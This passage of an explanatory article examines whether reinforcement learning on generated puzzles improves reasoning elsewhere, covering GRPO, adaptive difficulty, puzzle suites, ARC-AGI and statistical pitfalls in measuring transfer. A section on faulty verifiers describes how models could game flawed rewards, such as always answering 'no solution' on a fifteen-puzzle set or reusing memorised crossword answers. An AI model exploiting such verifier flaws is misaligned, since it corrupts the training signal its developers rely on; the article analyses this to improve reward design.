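# Does reinforcement learning on synthetic puzzles improve reasoning elsewhere? The transfer evidence and the ARC-AGI results

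## The question and the background it needs

Reinforcement learning on synthetic puzzles is a way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One program writes a puzzle, the model answers it, and a second program checks the answer. The training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Researchers have done this with Sudoku, logic riddles, mazes and many other puzzle types. An ordinary program can already solve a Sudoku in a fraction of a second, so researchers train models on puzzles in the hope that they will reason better about other things. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

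A developer might train a model on Sudoku and logic puzzles, then test it on a mathematics olympiad paper. We could reasonably expect no improvement, since Sudoku doesn't teach theorems about prime numbers. But the training could also help, because solving a hard Sudoku or an olympiad problem involves trying a case, following it until it fails, then going back to try another.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, came close to running that experiment. They took a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on four pencil puzzles (Bridges, Pattern, Undead and Galaxies) and no mathematics problems. Given 32 attempts at each of 100 hard olympiad problems, the model got at least one right answer on 16 problems before this training and on 36 afterwards. It is harder to say what this improvement shows, because that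 depends on what went into the training.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

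Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. Developers train the network on a very large collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting the weights to give higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Formally, they minimise the average of −log p(next token | text so far). A model gets most of its mathematical knowledge at this stage, well before any training on puzzles.

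A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To fix this, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means collecting prompts with good answers, often written by a stronger model, and training the model to reproduce the answers. If those answers include intermediate steps, the model learns to write out its own steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This helps because the model can use the steps it has already written to compute the next one. A chain of thought can be long, and in the pencil-puzzle experiment the answers ran to more than 25,000 tokens.

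Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning does not need a good answer to copy. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for the research institute Epoch AI about the trade in training tasks, describe a loop in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights in favour of whatever succeeded. When the grader is a program that can confirm a correct answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR needs only a way to recognise a good answer and some successes to start from, because if every attempt fails, the scores don't show which was better.

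That last point explains why Maniparambil and colleagues began the pencil-puzzle experiment with fine-tuning. The untrained model could barely solve the puzzles, so they first trained it on correct solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model. This step alone raised the number of olympiad problems solved from 16 to 23. Ordinary RLVR on the puzzles then raised it to 29. A second version of the RLVR stage, with a bonus for correct answers that the fine-tuned model would rarely have produced, raised it to 36 instead. So imitating another model accounted for 7 of the 20 extra problems and reinforcement learning for 13, but reinforcement learning without the bonus added only 6.

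These figures are pass@32 scores, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 attempts. A problem that a model gets right once in a hundred tries has a 1 − 0.99³², or 28%, chance of counting as solved. The bonus made only a modest difference to pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, which is closer to what a user who asks once gets.

### Why generate puzzles at all

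Good training tasks are expensive. Most prices Barber and Denain heard for a single purpose-built task were between $200 and $2,000. Existing exams and contests are cheaper but limited in number, and text scraped from the internet is often wrong. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) describes this dependence on human-written and scraped problems as a bottleneck for the method, and offers a library of more than 100 types of puzzles and exercises as a way around it.

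Each type in such a library is an environment, which consists of a prompt template, a generator that fills it with a fresh problem, and a verifier that checks the answer. For Sudoku, the generator can start from a completed grid and blank out cells as long as the puzzle still has only one solution. The verifier checks that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the given digits are still in place. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, so the supply will not run out, and the developer can make the puzzles harder as the model improves. Checking a Sudoku requires no knowledge of how to solve one. For many tasks, a verifier is easier to write than a set of worked solutions, and *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) builds on this asymmetry.

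Some evidence suggests that generated problems can replace human-written ones in training. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares a model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with one trained on 20,000 generated problems from four environments. The second model did better on mathematics tests and, when given ten tries, on contest programming. The generated problems were about code, though, so the result is stronger evidence for training on generated problems than for training on puzzles.

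In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that generated tasks are less varied and give weaker reward signals, so using them to save money is a false economy. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each cost $480, and using the task five times costs $2,400, so they see little sense in economising on the task itself. Their company sells hand-built environments, which is a reason for some caution. Their estimate also assumes very long attempts at office-style or software work. With answers of 25,000 tokens, as in the pencil-puzzle experiment, 64 attempts would cost $24 at the same price, and a 7-billion-parameter model is far cheaper to run than the one they priced. Their objection about variety still applies, because a Sudoku generator can produce unlimited puzzles but only Sudokus.

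The value of training on puzzles therefore depends on transfer, meaning a change in performance on tasks that were not part of the training. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that with unlimited training data, experimenters can train a system to any level of skill at a task, which hides how well the system generalises. For example, a perfect Sudoku score after training on a million Sudokus would not show how well the system handles other tasks.

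### The tests

To look for transfer, researchers mostly borrow tests that other people built for other purposes. Eight of them recur in the experiments.

- GSM8K consists of short word problems at primary-school level, each needing a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH collects problems from American high-school competitions. Many experiments use a sample of 500, known as MATH500.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder competition with 30 problems a year. One problem more or less moves a score by 3.3 points. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) averages ten runs to steady the result, which evens out lucky sampling but cannot add problems.
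- OlymMATH has 100 easier and 100 hard olympiad problems with numerical answers. Sun, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, took them from printed magazines and textbooks, so that models were less likely to have met them in pretraining. They built it partly because strong models had largely used up GSM8K and MATH.
- OMEGA comes from 40 program-written mathematics templates. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, pair training and test problems so that the test calls for a harder instance of a known method, a combination of methods, or a different approach altogether.
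- LiveCodeBench is a running collection of programming-contest problems, which a checker marks by running the model's code.
- GPQA contains multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at postgraduate level.
- BBEH, short for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, covers general reasoning through 23 tasks, from Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.

These tests vary widely in how closely they resemble puzzles. In one BBEH task, dancers repeatedly swap partners and the model must work out who ends up with whom; another gives walking directions across a map of diamond-shaped tiles. OMEGA includes a "logic & puzzles" category, with problems such as counting the paths through a grid with blocked cells. If a puzzle-trained model improves on these tasks, it has transferred its skill only to similar problems. A gain on GPQA, where much of the difficulty lies in knowing the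 science, would be more surprising.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. He intended it as a test that nobody could prepare for by practising the tasks. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2024, now runs it.

In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input and has to construct its output. It has two attempts, and a single wrong cell makes an attempt wrong. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a miniature example with two-by-two grids, in which each input has one coloured cell and the output is filled with that colour. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, with rules such as "objects fall down". They require no language or specialist knowledge,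 only ideas that small children have, such as counting and the persistence of objects. A language model normally receives the grids as rows of digits.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format and makes the rules harder. In one task the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of matching shape. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues had volunteers try the candidate tasks and kept for evaluation only those that at least two people had solved. The average time per task was 2.7 minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a third version made of interactive games, gives about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task and 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 task. One reason for making ARC-AGI-2 was that crude search had worked on ARC-AGI-1. The entries to a 2020 competition, mostly programs that tried huge numbers of candidate rules, had together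 solved 49% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. By September 2026, ARC-AGI-1 was nearly saturated, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

Both versions of ARC-AGI divide their tasks by who may see them. ARC Prize's web pages *ARC-AGI-1* and *ARC-AGI-2* give the sizes of these groups.

| Task set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone |
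| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | Nobody in public, but companies' servers receive them during tests |
| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties |

Scores for commercial models come from the semi-private set, because testing such a model requires sending it the tasks. ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep them, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. Competitions use the private set. ARC-AGI-1's private set still leaked information slowly, because organisers reused the same 100 tasks from 2020 to 2024 and gave out roughly 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the tasks. ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks are also easier than its hidden ones, so models tend to score higher on them even if nobody has cheated. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of ARC-AGI-2's three evaluation sets to within about one percentage point.

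### Two ways to read a gain

If a puzzle-trained model scores higher on some of these tests, it may have become better at reasoning in general, at whatever Sudoku, olympiad problems and coloured grids have in common. Maniparambil and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and they have evidence besides the scores. They split the model's working on the olympiad problems into short labelled steps. After fine-tuning on puzzle solutions alone, the average answer contained 19.6 such steps, up from 2.8, and 4.0 explicit checks, up from 0.1, so habits from the puzzles had clearly carried over to the mathematics.

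The gain may instead come from something specific to the test or the training data. On a test with 30 problems, a gain of a few points can be luck. The model may also have seen the test problems, or close copies of them, in pretraining. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that something similar can happen on their own benchmark without any copying, because hidden tasks that closely resemble the public ones lose much of their novelty for a model trained on enough public ones. In the pencil-puzzle experiment, the training data contained no mathematics, but the model imitated solutions from DeepSeek Reasoner, which had itself trained heavily on mathematics, and the checking habits may have come from that training.

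The gains may also depend on the starting model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of about the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the same kinds of generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry exercises. On GSM8K, each gained half a point, less than the standard error. On MATH, Qwen gained 9.7 points and Llama 1.1, although Llama had the longer training run. If the exercises had improved reasoning in general, the two gains on MATH would probably have been closer. Perhaps Llama learns less from this kind of training, but that would also mean that much of Qwen's gain is due to the model rather than the exercises.

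## How a language model is trained on generated puzzles

Training on puzzles repeats one short cycle, often hundreds of times. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, published the whole procedure for a suite of 400 puzzle types, which they used on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One step of their training goes like this:

1. The software picks an environment at random, say Sudoku, and a difficulty level from the range currently open for that environment.
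2. The generator writes a problem at that level, and the software inserts it into the environment's prompt template.
3. The model answers the prompt 16 times. Each complete answer, including its reasoning, is a rollout. The rollouts differ because the software picks each token partly by chance.
4. The verifier checks each rollout and returns a reward.
5. The software compares the 16 rewards and gives each rollout an advantage, a number that is positive if the rollout did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse.
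6. Once it has 128 such problems, the software adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely.

The next step starts from the adjusted model. Each step uses 2,048 rollouts, or generated answers, and producing them takes most of the computing. A run took between two and eight days on eight high-end graphics processors.

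### What an environment contains

Zeng and colleagues write an environment as E = (I, P, R), where I is the prompt template, P is the generator and R is the verifier. Given a difficulty level d, the generator draws random parameters p, such as the digits of a Sudoku grid. Filling the template with p produces the prompt. The verifier then computes the reward R_p(o) for the model's output o.

The Sudoku template states the rules and the output format, with a gap for the grid. The generator starts from a standard completed grid, shuffles it in ways that keep it valid, such as swapping two rows that run through the same boxes or exchanging all the 3s and 7s, and then blanks out random cells. The level limits the size of the boxes, so grids can be up to 4 by 4 cells at level 0 and up to the usual 9 by 9 at level 1. The verifier returns 1 for a grid that obeys the rules, 0 for one that breaks them,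 and −1 for output it cannot read as a grid.

Blanking cells at random can leave a puzzle with several solutions. If the verifier compared answers with the original grid, it would reject some correct ones, so it checks whether each answer follows the puzzle's rules. It must also check that the answer keeps the given digits, or the model could earn the full reward by returning the same valid grid every time.

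When a puzzle has only one right answer, a program can check the model's answer by comparing it with the correct one. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) pairs each generated puzzle with a solver program, and a validator checks whether the model's answer matches the solver's, ignoring differences in formatting. The sorting environment of Zeng and colleagues is similar. A program can easily sort the list, but the model may not run code and has to work through the list in text, much as a pupil practises long multiplication without a calculator.

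Some environments build each problem from its answer, so they don't need a solver. For an integration problem, the generator makes up a function and differentiates it, and the model has to find an antiderivative of the result. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares it with the problem. This way the program only has to differentiate, which is routine, and avoids integration, where many problems have no simple formula as an answer.

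Rewards can also give partial credit. In the sorting environment, a list of the right length earns (x/N)¹⁰, where x of its N positions are correct. Nine correct positions out of ten earn 0.35, and five earn about 0.001. Stojanovski and colleagues give 1.0 for a correct answer and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. Their reward curves jump at the start of training partly because the model learns the format, so a rising reward alone does not show that reasoning has improved.

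### From rewards to a weight update

The calculation in step 5 usually follows group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a group of rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

If two of eight rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages add up to zero. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

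An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward, and compares each rollout's reward with the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing. The project page for ByteDance Seed's *Enigmata*, a suite of 36 puzzle types, describes training with a variant of PPO rather than GRPO.

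Leaving aside some safeguards, such as a limit on how far one update can shift a token's probability, GRPO changes the weights in the direction

g = (1/G) Σ A_i ∇ log π(o_i | q).

Here π(o_i | q) is the probability the model gives to rollout o_i in response to question q, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises it fastest. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a mistake in a rollout that still ends with the right answer also becomes more likely. Only the comparison across many rollouts can correct this.

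If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, they all receive the same reward. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how the update depends on the number of correct rollouts. With k correct rollouts out of G, the update equals the standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, times the difference between the average direction for correct rollouts and the average direction for wrong ones. For groups of eight, that factor is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.43 when two are, 0.33 when one is, and zero when none or all are. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which squares the factor. A group of eight with one success then gets 44% of the weight of an evenly split group, instead of 66%. The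 division therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy problems.

Groups often produce no update because their rollouts all succeed or all fail. If the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens to a group of G rollouts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, the probability is less than 1% if the model solves the problem half the time, and 66% if it solves it 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with the success rates of one 8-billion-parameter model. They found that 44% of groups would produce no update at eight rollouts per problem, and 17% would still produce none at 64.

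### Keeping the problems at the right difficulty

The simplest remedy is to throw these groups away. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, samples more problems than it needs and drops those whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. This avoids useless updates, but generating the discarded answers still uses compute. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter also shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty, because hard problems are the most likely to yield eight failures and be dropped. It instead adapts the amount of sampling to each problem. For the problem solved 5% of the time, going from 8 rollouts to 64 would cut the chance of a useless group from 66% to about 4%, but would take eight times the compute.

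Generated puzzles allow another solution, because the software can generate easier or harder problems. In RLVE (reinforcement learning with adaptive verifiable environments), every environment starts at level 0. The software counts how many rollouts at the highest open level are correct. After at least 128 rollouts, it opens the next level if at least 90% were correct, then restarts the count. It keeps at most four levels open, so when level 4 opens, level 0 closes and the model stops training on the easiest problems.

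With a threshold of 90%, the model has nearly mastered a level before the next one opens, but most problems at that level are still useful for training. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one failure about 81% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues compared adaptive with fixed difficulty on two tasks, sorting lists and multiplying whole numbers, using a 7-billion-parameter base model. The fixed runs drew difficulty levels evenly from 0–1, 0–20 or 0–100. When the range was too easy, the model mastered all of it, the share of problems with mixed results fell to zero and learning stopped. When the range was too hard, the model kept learning, but far fewer problems gave mixed results than in the adaptive run, and the model scored lower. Adaptive training did about as well as the 0–20 range or better, even though that range had an unfair advantage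 because the test on the same task used the same levels.

Zeng and colleagues then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest open level ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0–20 for all environments did consistently worse than adaptive difficulty. That range covers every level the adaptive runs used, but 8 of its 21 levels are above the highest level any of those runs reached. The experiment therefore shows that one shared range works badly, but it doesn't compare adaptive difficulty with a fixed range chosen well for each environment. They reply that nobody could tune hundreds of ranges by hand. This is probably true, and it makes the method useful even if careful tuning could match it.

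The score in that comparison came from 50 environments that the researchers had kept out of training, but some of these closely resemble training environments. The researchers held out CountdownClose but trained on CountdownEqual, and held out MinimumSpanningTree but trained on MinimumSpanningTreeCounting. The result is therefore good evidence that adaptive difficulty helps a model learn puzzles, but weaker evidence about reasoning on other kinds of tasks.

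Stojanovski and colleagues found a similar benefit in a much smaller experiment, in which models learned to spell words backwards. One model began with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones whenever its performance passed 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster than a model that saw all lengths from the start, and ended up better even on the longest words.

### What the suites contain

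Much of the evidence on transfer comes from four puzzle suites: Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski and colleagues), Enigmata (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), SynLogic (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) and RLVE-Gym (Zeng and colleagues).

| Suite | Size | Contents | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Over 100 generators | Algebra, arithmetic, geometry, algorithms, code, graphs, logic, cognition, games | Adjustable settings for each generator |
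| Enigmata | 36 tasks in 7 categories | Puzzles such as Sudoku, Minesweeper, Countdown and sliding tiles | Adjustable; its test has easy, medium and hard levels |
| SynLogic | 35 tasks | Well-known logic puzzles and task types from existing reasoning tests | Adjustable for most tasks; its training data come in an easy and a hard version |
| RLVE-Gym | 400 environments | Programming-contest problems, mathematical operations, optimisation, classical algorithms, logic puzzles | Adapts during training |

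The suites' sizes are hard to compare because they divide puzzles differently. RLVE-Gym has one environment for Binario, a puzzle in which the solver fills a grid with two symbols, and counts Binario without one of its rules as another. Much of RLVE-Gym consists of counting, graph and number problems that look more like programming contest exercises than newspaper puzzles. Programming tests are therefore closer to the training problems in RLVE-Gym than to Sudoku.

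Liu and colleagues used other models to set the difficulty of SynLogic's puzzles. The hardest settings were those at which DeepSeek R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini, both strong reasoning models at the time, could still solve a puzzle at least once in ten tries. For the easiest settings, they looked for levels at which ordinary chat models succeeded no more than half the time. They lowered the difficulty for their smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, but it still never solved a training problem in eight of the 35 tasks, so they trained it on the other 27.

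Some suites also overlap with the tests researchers use to look for transfer. SynLogic borrows task types from BBEH, and Liu and colleagues report BBEH scores. They confirmed that no training problem was identical to a test problem, but a model can still benefit from practising the same type of task. SynLogic also includes existing ARC-AGI data, and the Enigmata training recipe adds ARC-AGI tasks to both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so ARC-AGI scores from these models partly reflect practice on the format. RLVE-Gym's list of environments has no ARC entry.

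### Broken puzzles and faulty verifiers

All of this relies on the verifier being right. Suppose that four of eight rollouts are correct but the verifier accepts only two of them. The rewards are then the same as in the earlier example. The two rejected answers get −0.58, just like the wrong ones, so the update makes these two correct answers less likely.

Accepting a wrong answer can do even more damage on hard problems. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. DAPO's filter would have discarded the group if the verifier had rejected all eight, but it keeps the group because of the mistake.

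Even a low error rate in the verifiers can matter. *AutoLogi* (2025), which used language models to write both puzzles and verifiers, reports that about 3% of the verification results were wrong. If these errors occurred at random, about 22% of groups of eight results would contain at least one. In practice, they tend to cluster in particular puzzle types, where a model can learn to exploit them.

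Enigmata is a published example. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, found so many defects in the suite that they corrected it before using it for experiments on tuning the training process. They fixed verifiers in 13 of the 36 puzzle families and rewrote the prompts for five families whose stated rules did not match what the verifier checked.

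Several verifiers rejected valid solutions. The verifier for magic squares (grids in which every row and column has the same sum) did not accept negative numbers, so it rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers. In Light Up, a puzzle about placing lamps on a grid, the verifier accepted only the one stored solution, although others also obeyed the rules. The Minesweeper verifier used an incomplete list of mines, so a model that correctly identified more mines than the list included often got no reward.

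Other defects rewarded the wrong thing. In the fifteen puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into order, and only half of all starting arrangements can be solved. Because of two sign errors in the program that checked solvability, 3,070 of the 6,024 boards were unsolvable, so a model could earn about half the available reward by always answering "no solution". Xu and colleagues replaced the unsolvable boards with ones made by sliding tiles from the finished position, which guarantees a solution. In Countdown and the 24 game, where the player must reach a target number using the four basic operations, the verifier also accepted other operators.

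They removed all the crosswords. A program had assembled these from a pool of clues and filled the gaps with arbitrary letters. Only 2.8% of the training crosswords had solutions containing only real words. In the evaluation data, 84.8% of the clues and answers also appeared word for word in the training data, so a model could do well from memory.

It is unclear how much harm these defects did. Xu and colleagues compare training on the original and the corrected data, but they did not re-test the older models with the corrected puzzles and verifiers, and they call the comparison approximate. The defects are most worrying for scores on Enigmata's own puzzles, where a faulty verifier can distort both the training and the test. An outside test such as AIME has its own answers, so a model can't raise its score there by exploiting a Countdown verifier.

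Better reward design can prevent some of the trouble. For yes-or-no puzzles, *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer, so random guessing earns less than 0 on average. This doesn't fix a faulty verifier. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write whole environments, but got ambiguous prompts, unreliable generators and verifiers that could not handle the variety of answers. They built all 400 environments by hand instead, so each new type of puzzle took an expert's time, even if the supply of problems is unlimited.

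## How generalisation is measured and what a fair test must control

Researchers test for transfer by comparing a model's scores, before and after training, on tasks it did not practise. This comparison can mislead if the test tasks are more similar to the training puzzles than they appear, or if the score rises mainly because of something other than better reasoning.

### How far a test is from the training

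Suppose a model trains on Sudoku grids of up to 6 by 6 cells. Its developers could then test it on any of the following, in rough order of distance from the training:

1. New instances, meaning Sudokus of the same size that did not come up in training.
2. Harder instances, such as 9 by 9 grids.
3. Held-out environments, meaning puzzle types kept out of training, such as Minesweeper.
4. Another subject, such as olympiad mathematics, programming or science questions.
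5. A task built to be unlike anything the model has trained on, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions or a stated goal.

Held-out environments vary in how much they differ from the training environments, because two puzzles with different names can be almost the same. ARC Prize used program length to make this judgement less subjective for its own games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. By that standard, CountdownClose would hardly be new to a model trained on CountdownEqual, since one search program could probably solve both.

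Distance also depends on the method a problem requires. Sun and colleagues used OMEGA to test this within mathematics. For each of its three kinds of generalisation, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,000 generated problems, then tested it on problems that differed in one specific way.

Exploratory generalisation means using a known method on a harder problem. For example, a model trained to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon is tested on a twelve-sided figure. Results varied by topic. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who owns what, training raised accuracy from 30% to 91% at the practised difficulty, and the model reached 83% on harder puzzles. On greatest common divisors, accuracy at the hardest level stayed at 3%, even when Sun and colleagues added all the easier levels to the training.

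Compositional generalisation means combining skills learned separately. A model might be trained to find common factors of whole numbers and to find roots of polynomials, then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. Training improved the separate skills, in one case from 13% to 69%, but typically added less than 6 percentage points on problems that combined two of them.

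Transformative generalisation means dropping a familiar method for a better one. In training, for example, the model counts the five-letter words it can form from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. The test problem is to count the words of length n that can be formed from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases doesn't work for a general n. The better method is to start with all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, because they need n copies of it. This gives 3ⁿ − 3. Accuracy on such problems stayed low after training and was often 0%. On one set, about the rank of matrices, accuracy started at 70% and fell by 30 points, perhaps because training had made the model rely more on the familiar method.

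So a test can share a subject with the training and still be beyond what the model can do. A test on a different subject may also call for similar methods. For example, an olympiad problem that can be solved by trying cases and backtracking could be closer to Sudoku than its subject suggests.

### New to the model or new to its developer

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives a reason to put less weight on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill across a range of tasks, taking into account how much those tasks differ from what it has seen before. On this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

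Chollet uses a lookup table to show how a developer can raise a system's skill by adding data. The table stores game situations with good moves, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With enough entries it could play any video game well, but it would generalise no better than it did with ten. Chollet therefore objected to tests made of freshly generated game levels, because developers can run the same generator to produce as much practice as they like. The same objection applies to tests drawn from a puzzle environment, which is also a generator of this kind.

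Nobody can apply the full definition to a language model, because that would require measuring everything the model learned in pretraining. Comparing one model before and after puzzle training avoids part of this problem, because both versions have the same knowledge from pretraining. Any real difference between them therefore comes from the later training, though not necessarily from the puzzles.

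Chollet also distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is handling tasks that are new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which is handling tasks that are new to both the system and its developer. BBEH problems, for example, are new to a model trained on SynLogic, but not to SynLogic's developers, who borrowed task types from BBEH.

A test can influence training even when none of its problems appear in the data, and these less obvious cases are probably more common. For example, a team might try five mixtures of puzzles and keep the one with the best AIME score. Any public test can be used this way, which is a reason to use hidden tasks and exams written after the training ended.

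### One attempt or many

Most studies report pass@1. To estimate pass@k for a larger number of attempts k, researchers sample n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct answer.

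If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the answers, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these include only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

A gain in pass@1 doesn't by itself show that a model can solve new problems. For example, a model that solves 40 of 100 problems half the time and never solves the other 60 has a pass@1 of 20%. If training raises this to 40%, the model may now solve the same 40 problems every time, or it may solve 80 problems half the time. Allowing 32 attempts per problem would distinguish the two cases, because pass@32 would stay at about 40% in the first and double to about 80% in the second. Maniparambil and colleagues criticise earlier puzzle-only studies for relying mainly on pass@1.

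DeepScaleR, a small model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, is a similar case. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared it with its starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR gained 9.0 points at pass@1 but only 0.2 at pass@10. Most of that gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems the starting model could already solve within ten tries. On AIME 2025, the gains were 4.4 and 2.2 points. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement from training is new ability.

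Very large values of k bring a different problem, because a model with enough attempts can reach the right answer without sound reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in 32 tries about 3% of the time, and in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Real models would do so more often, since they guess better than random.

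### The error on a 30-question test

Suppose a model answers each of the 30 questions in a year's AIME once and gets 12 right, a score of 40%. If we treat the questions as a random draw from those the examiners might have set, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or about 9 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores, if they are independent, is almost 13 points. A 5-point gain after puzzle training could therefore easily be due to chance.

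Many researchers sample each question several times and average the results. This removes only part of the error. If the model solves question i with probability pᵢ, and the researchers sample m answers to each of N questions, the variance of the score is

(1/N) × [Var(pᵢ) + mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / m].

Repetition shrinks the term divided by m, which is random variation from sampling the answers, but not Var(pᵢ), which reflects which questions happened to be on the test.

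Hochlehnert and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of the error from sampling and the error from the choice of questions. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The total error of a single run at that accuracy is 8.3 points, and subtracting the variances leaves about 6.7 points for the choice of questions. Averaging ten runs reduces the sampling error from 4.8 points to 1.5, but the total error only falls from 8.3 to 6.9. On AIME 2025, which has different questions, the same model averaged 22.3%.

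Giving two models the same questions removes some of the chance variation from the comparison, because a hard test lowers both scores. But the test may happen to contain many questions of the kind that the training helped with, which would overstate the gain. Using more questions reduces this risk. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

The same reasoning applies to the pencil-puzzle experiment, which tested four models on 100 olympiad problems. If we treat their scores as independent, each step of 6 or 7 points is about as large as its standard error, whereas the total gain of 20 points is more than three times its standard error. The true standard errors are probably smaller, since all four models attempted the same problems. Even so, the experiment gives much better evidence that the whole recipe helped than that any single stage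 did.

### Higher scores without better reasoning

Even a large, repeatable gain may come only from the model learning to format its answers correctly. On MATH500, the checker typically looks for the final answer inside the "boxed" command and may mark a correct answer wrong if the command is missing.

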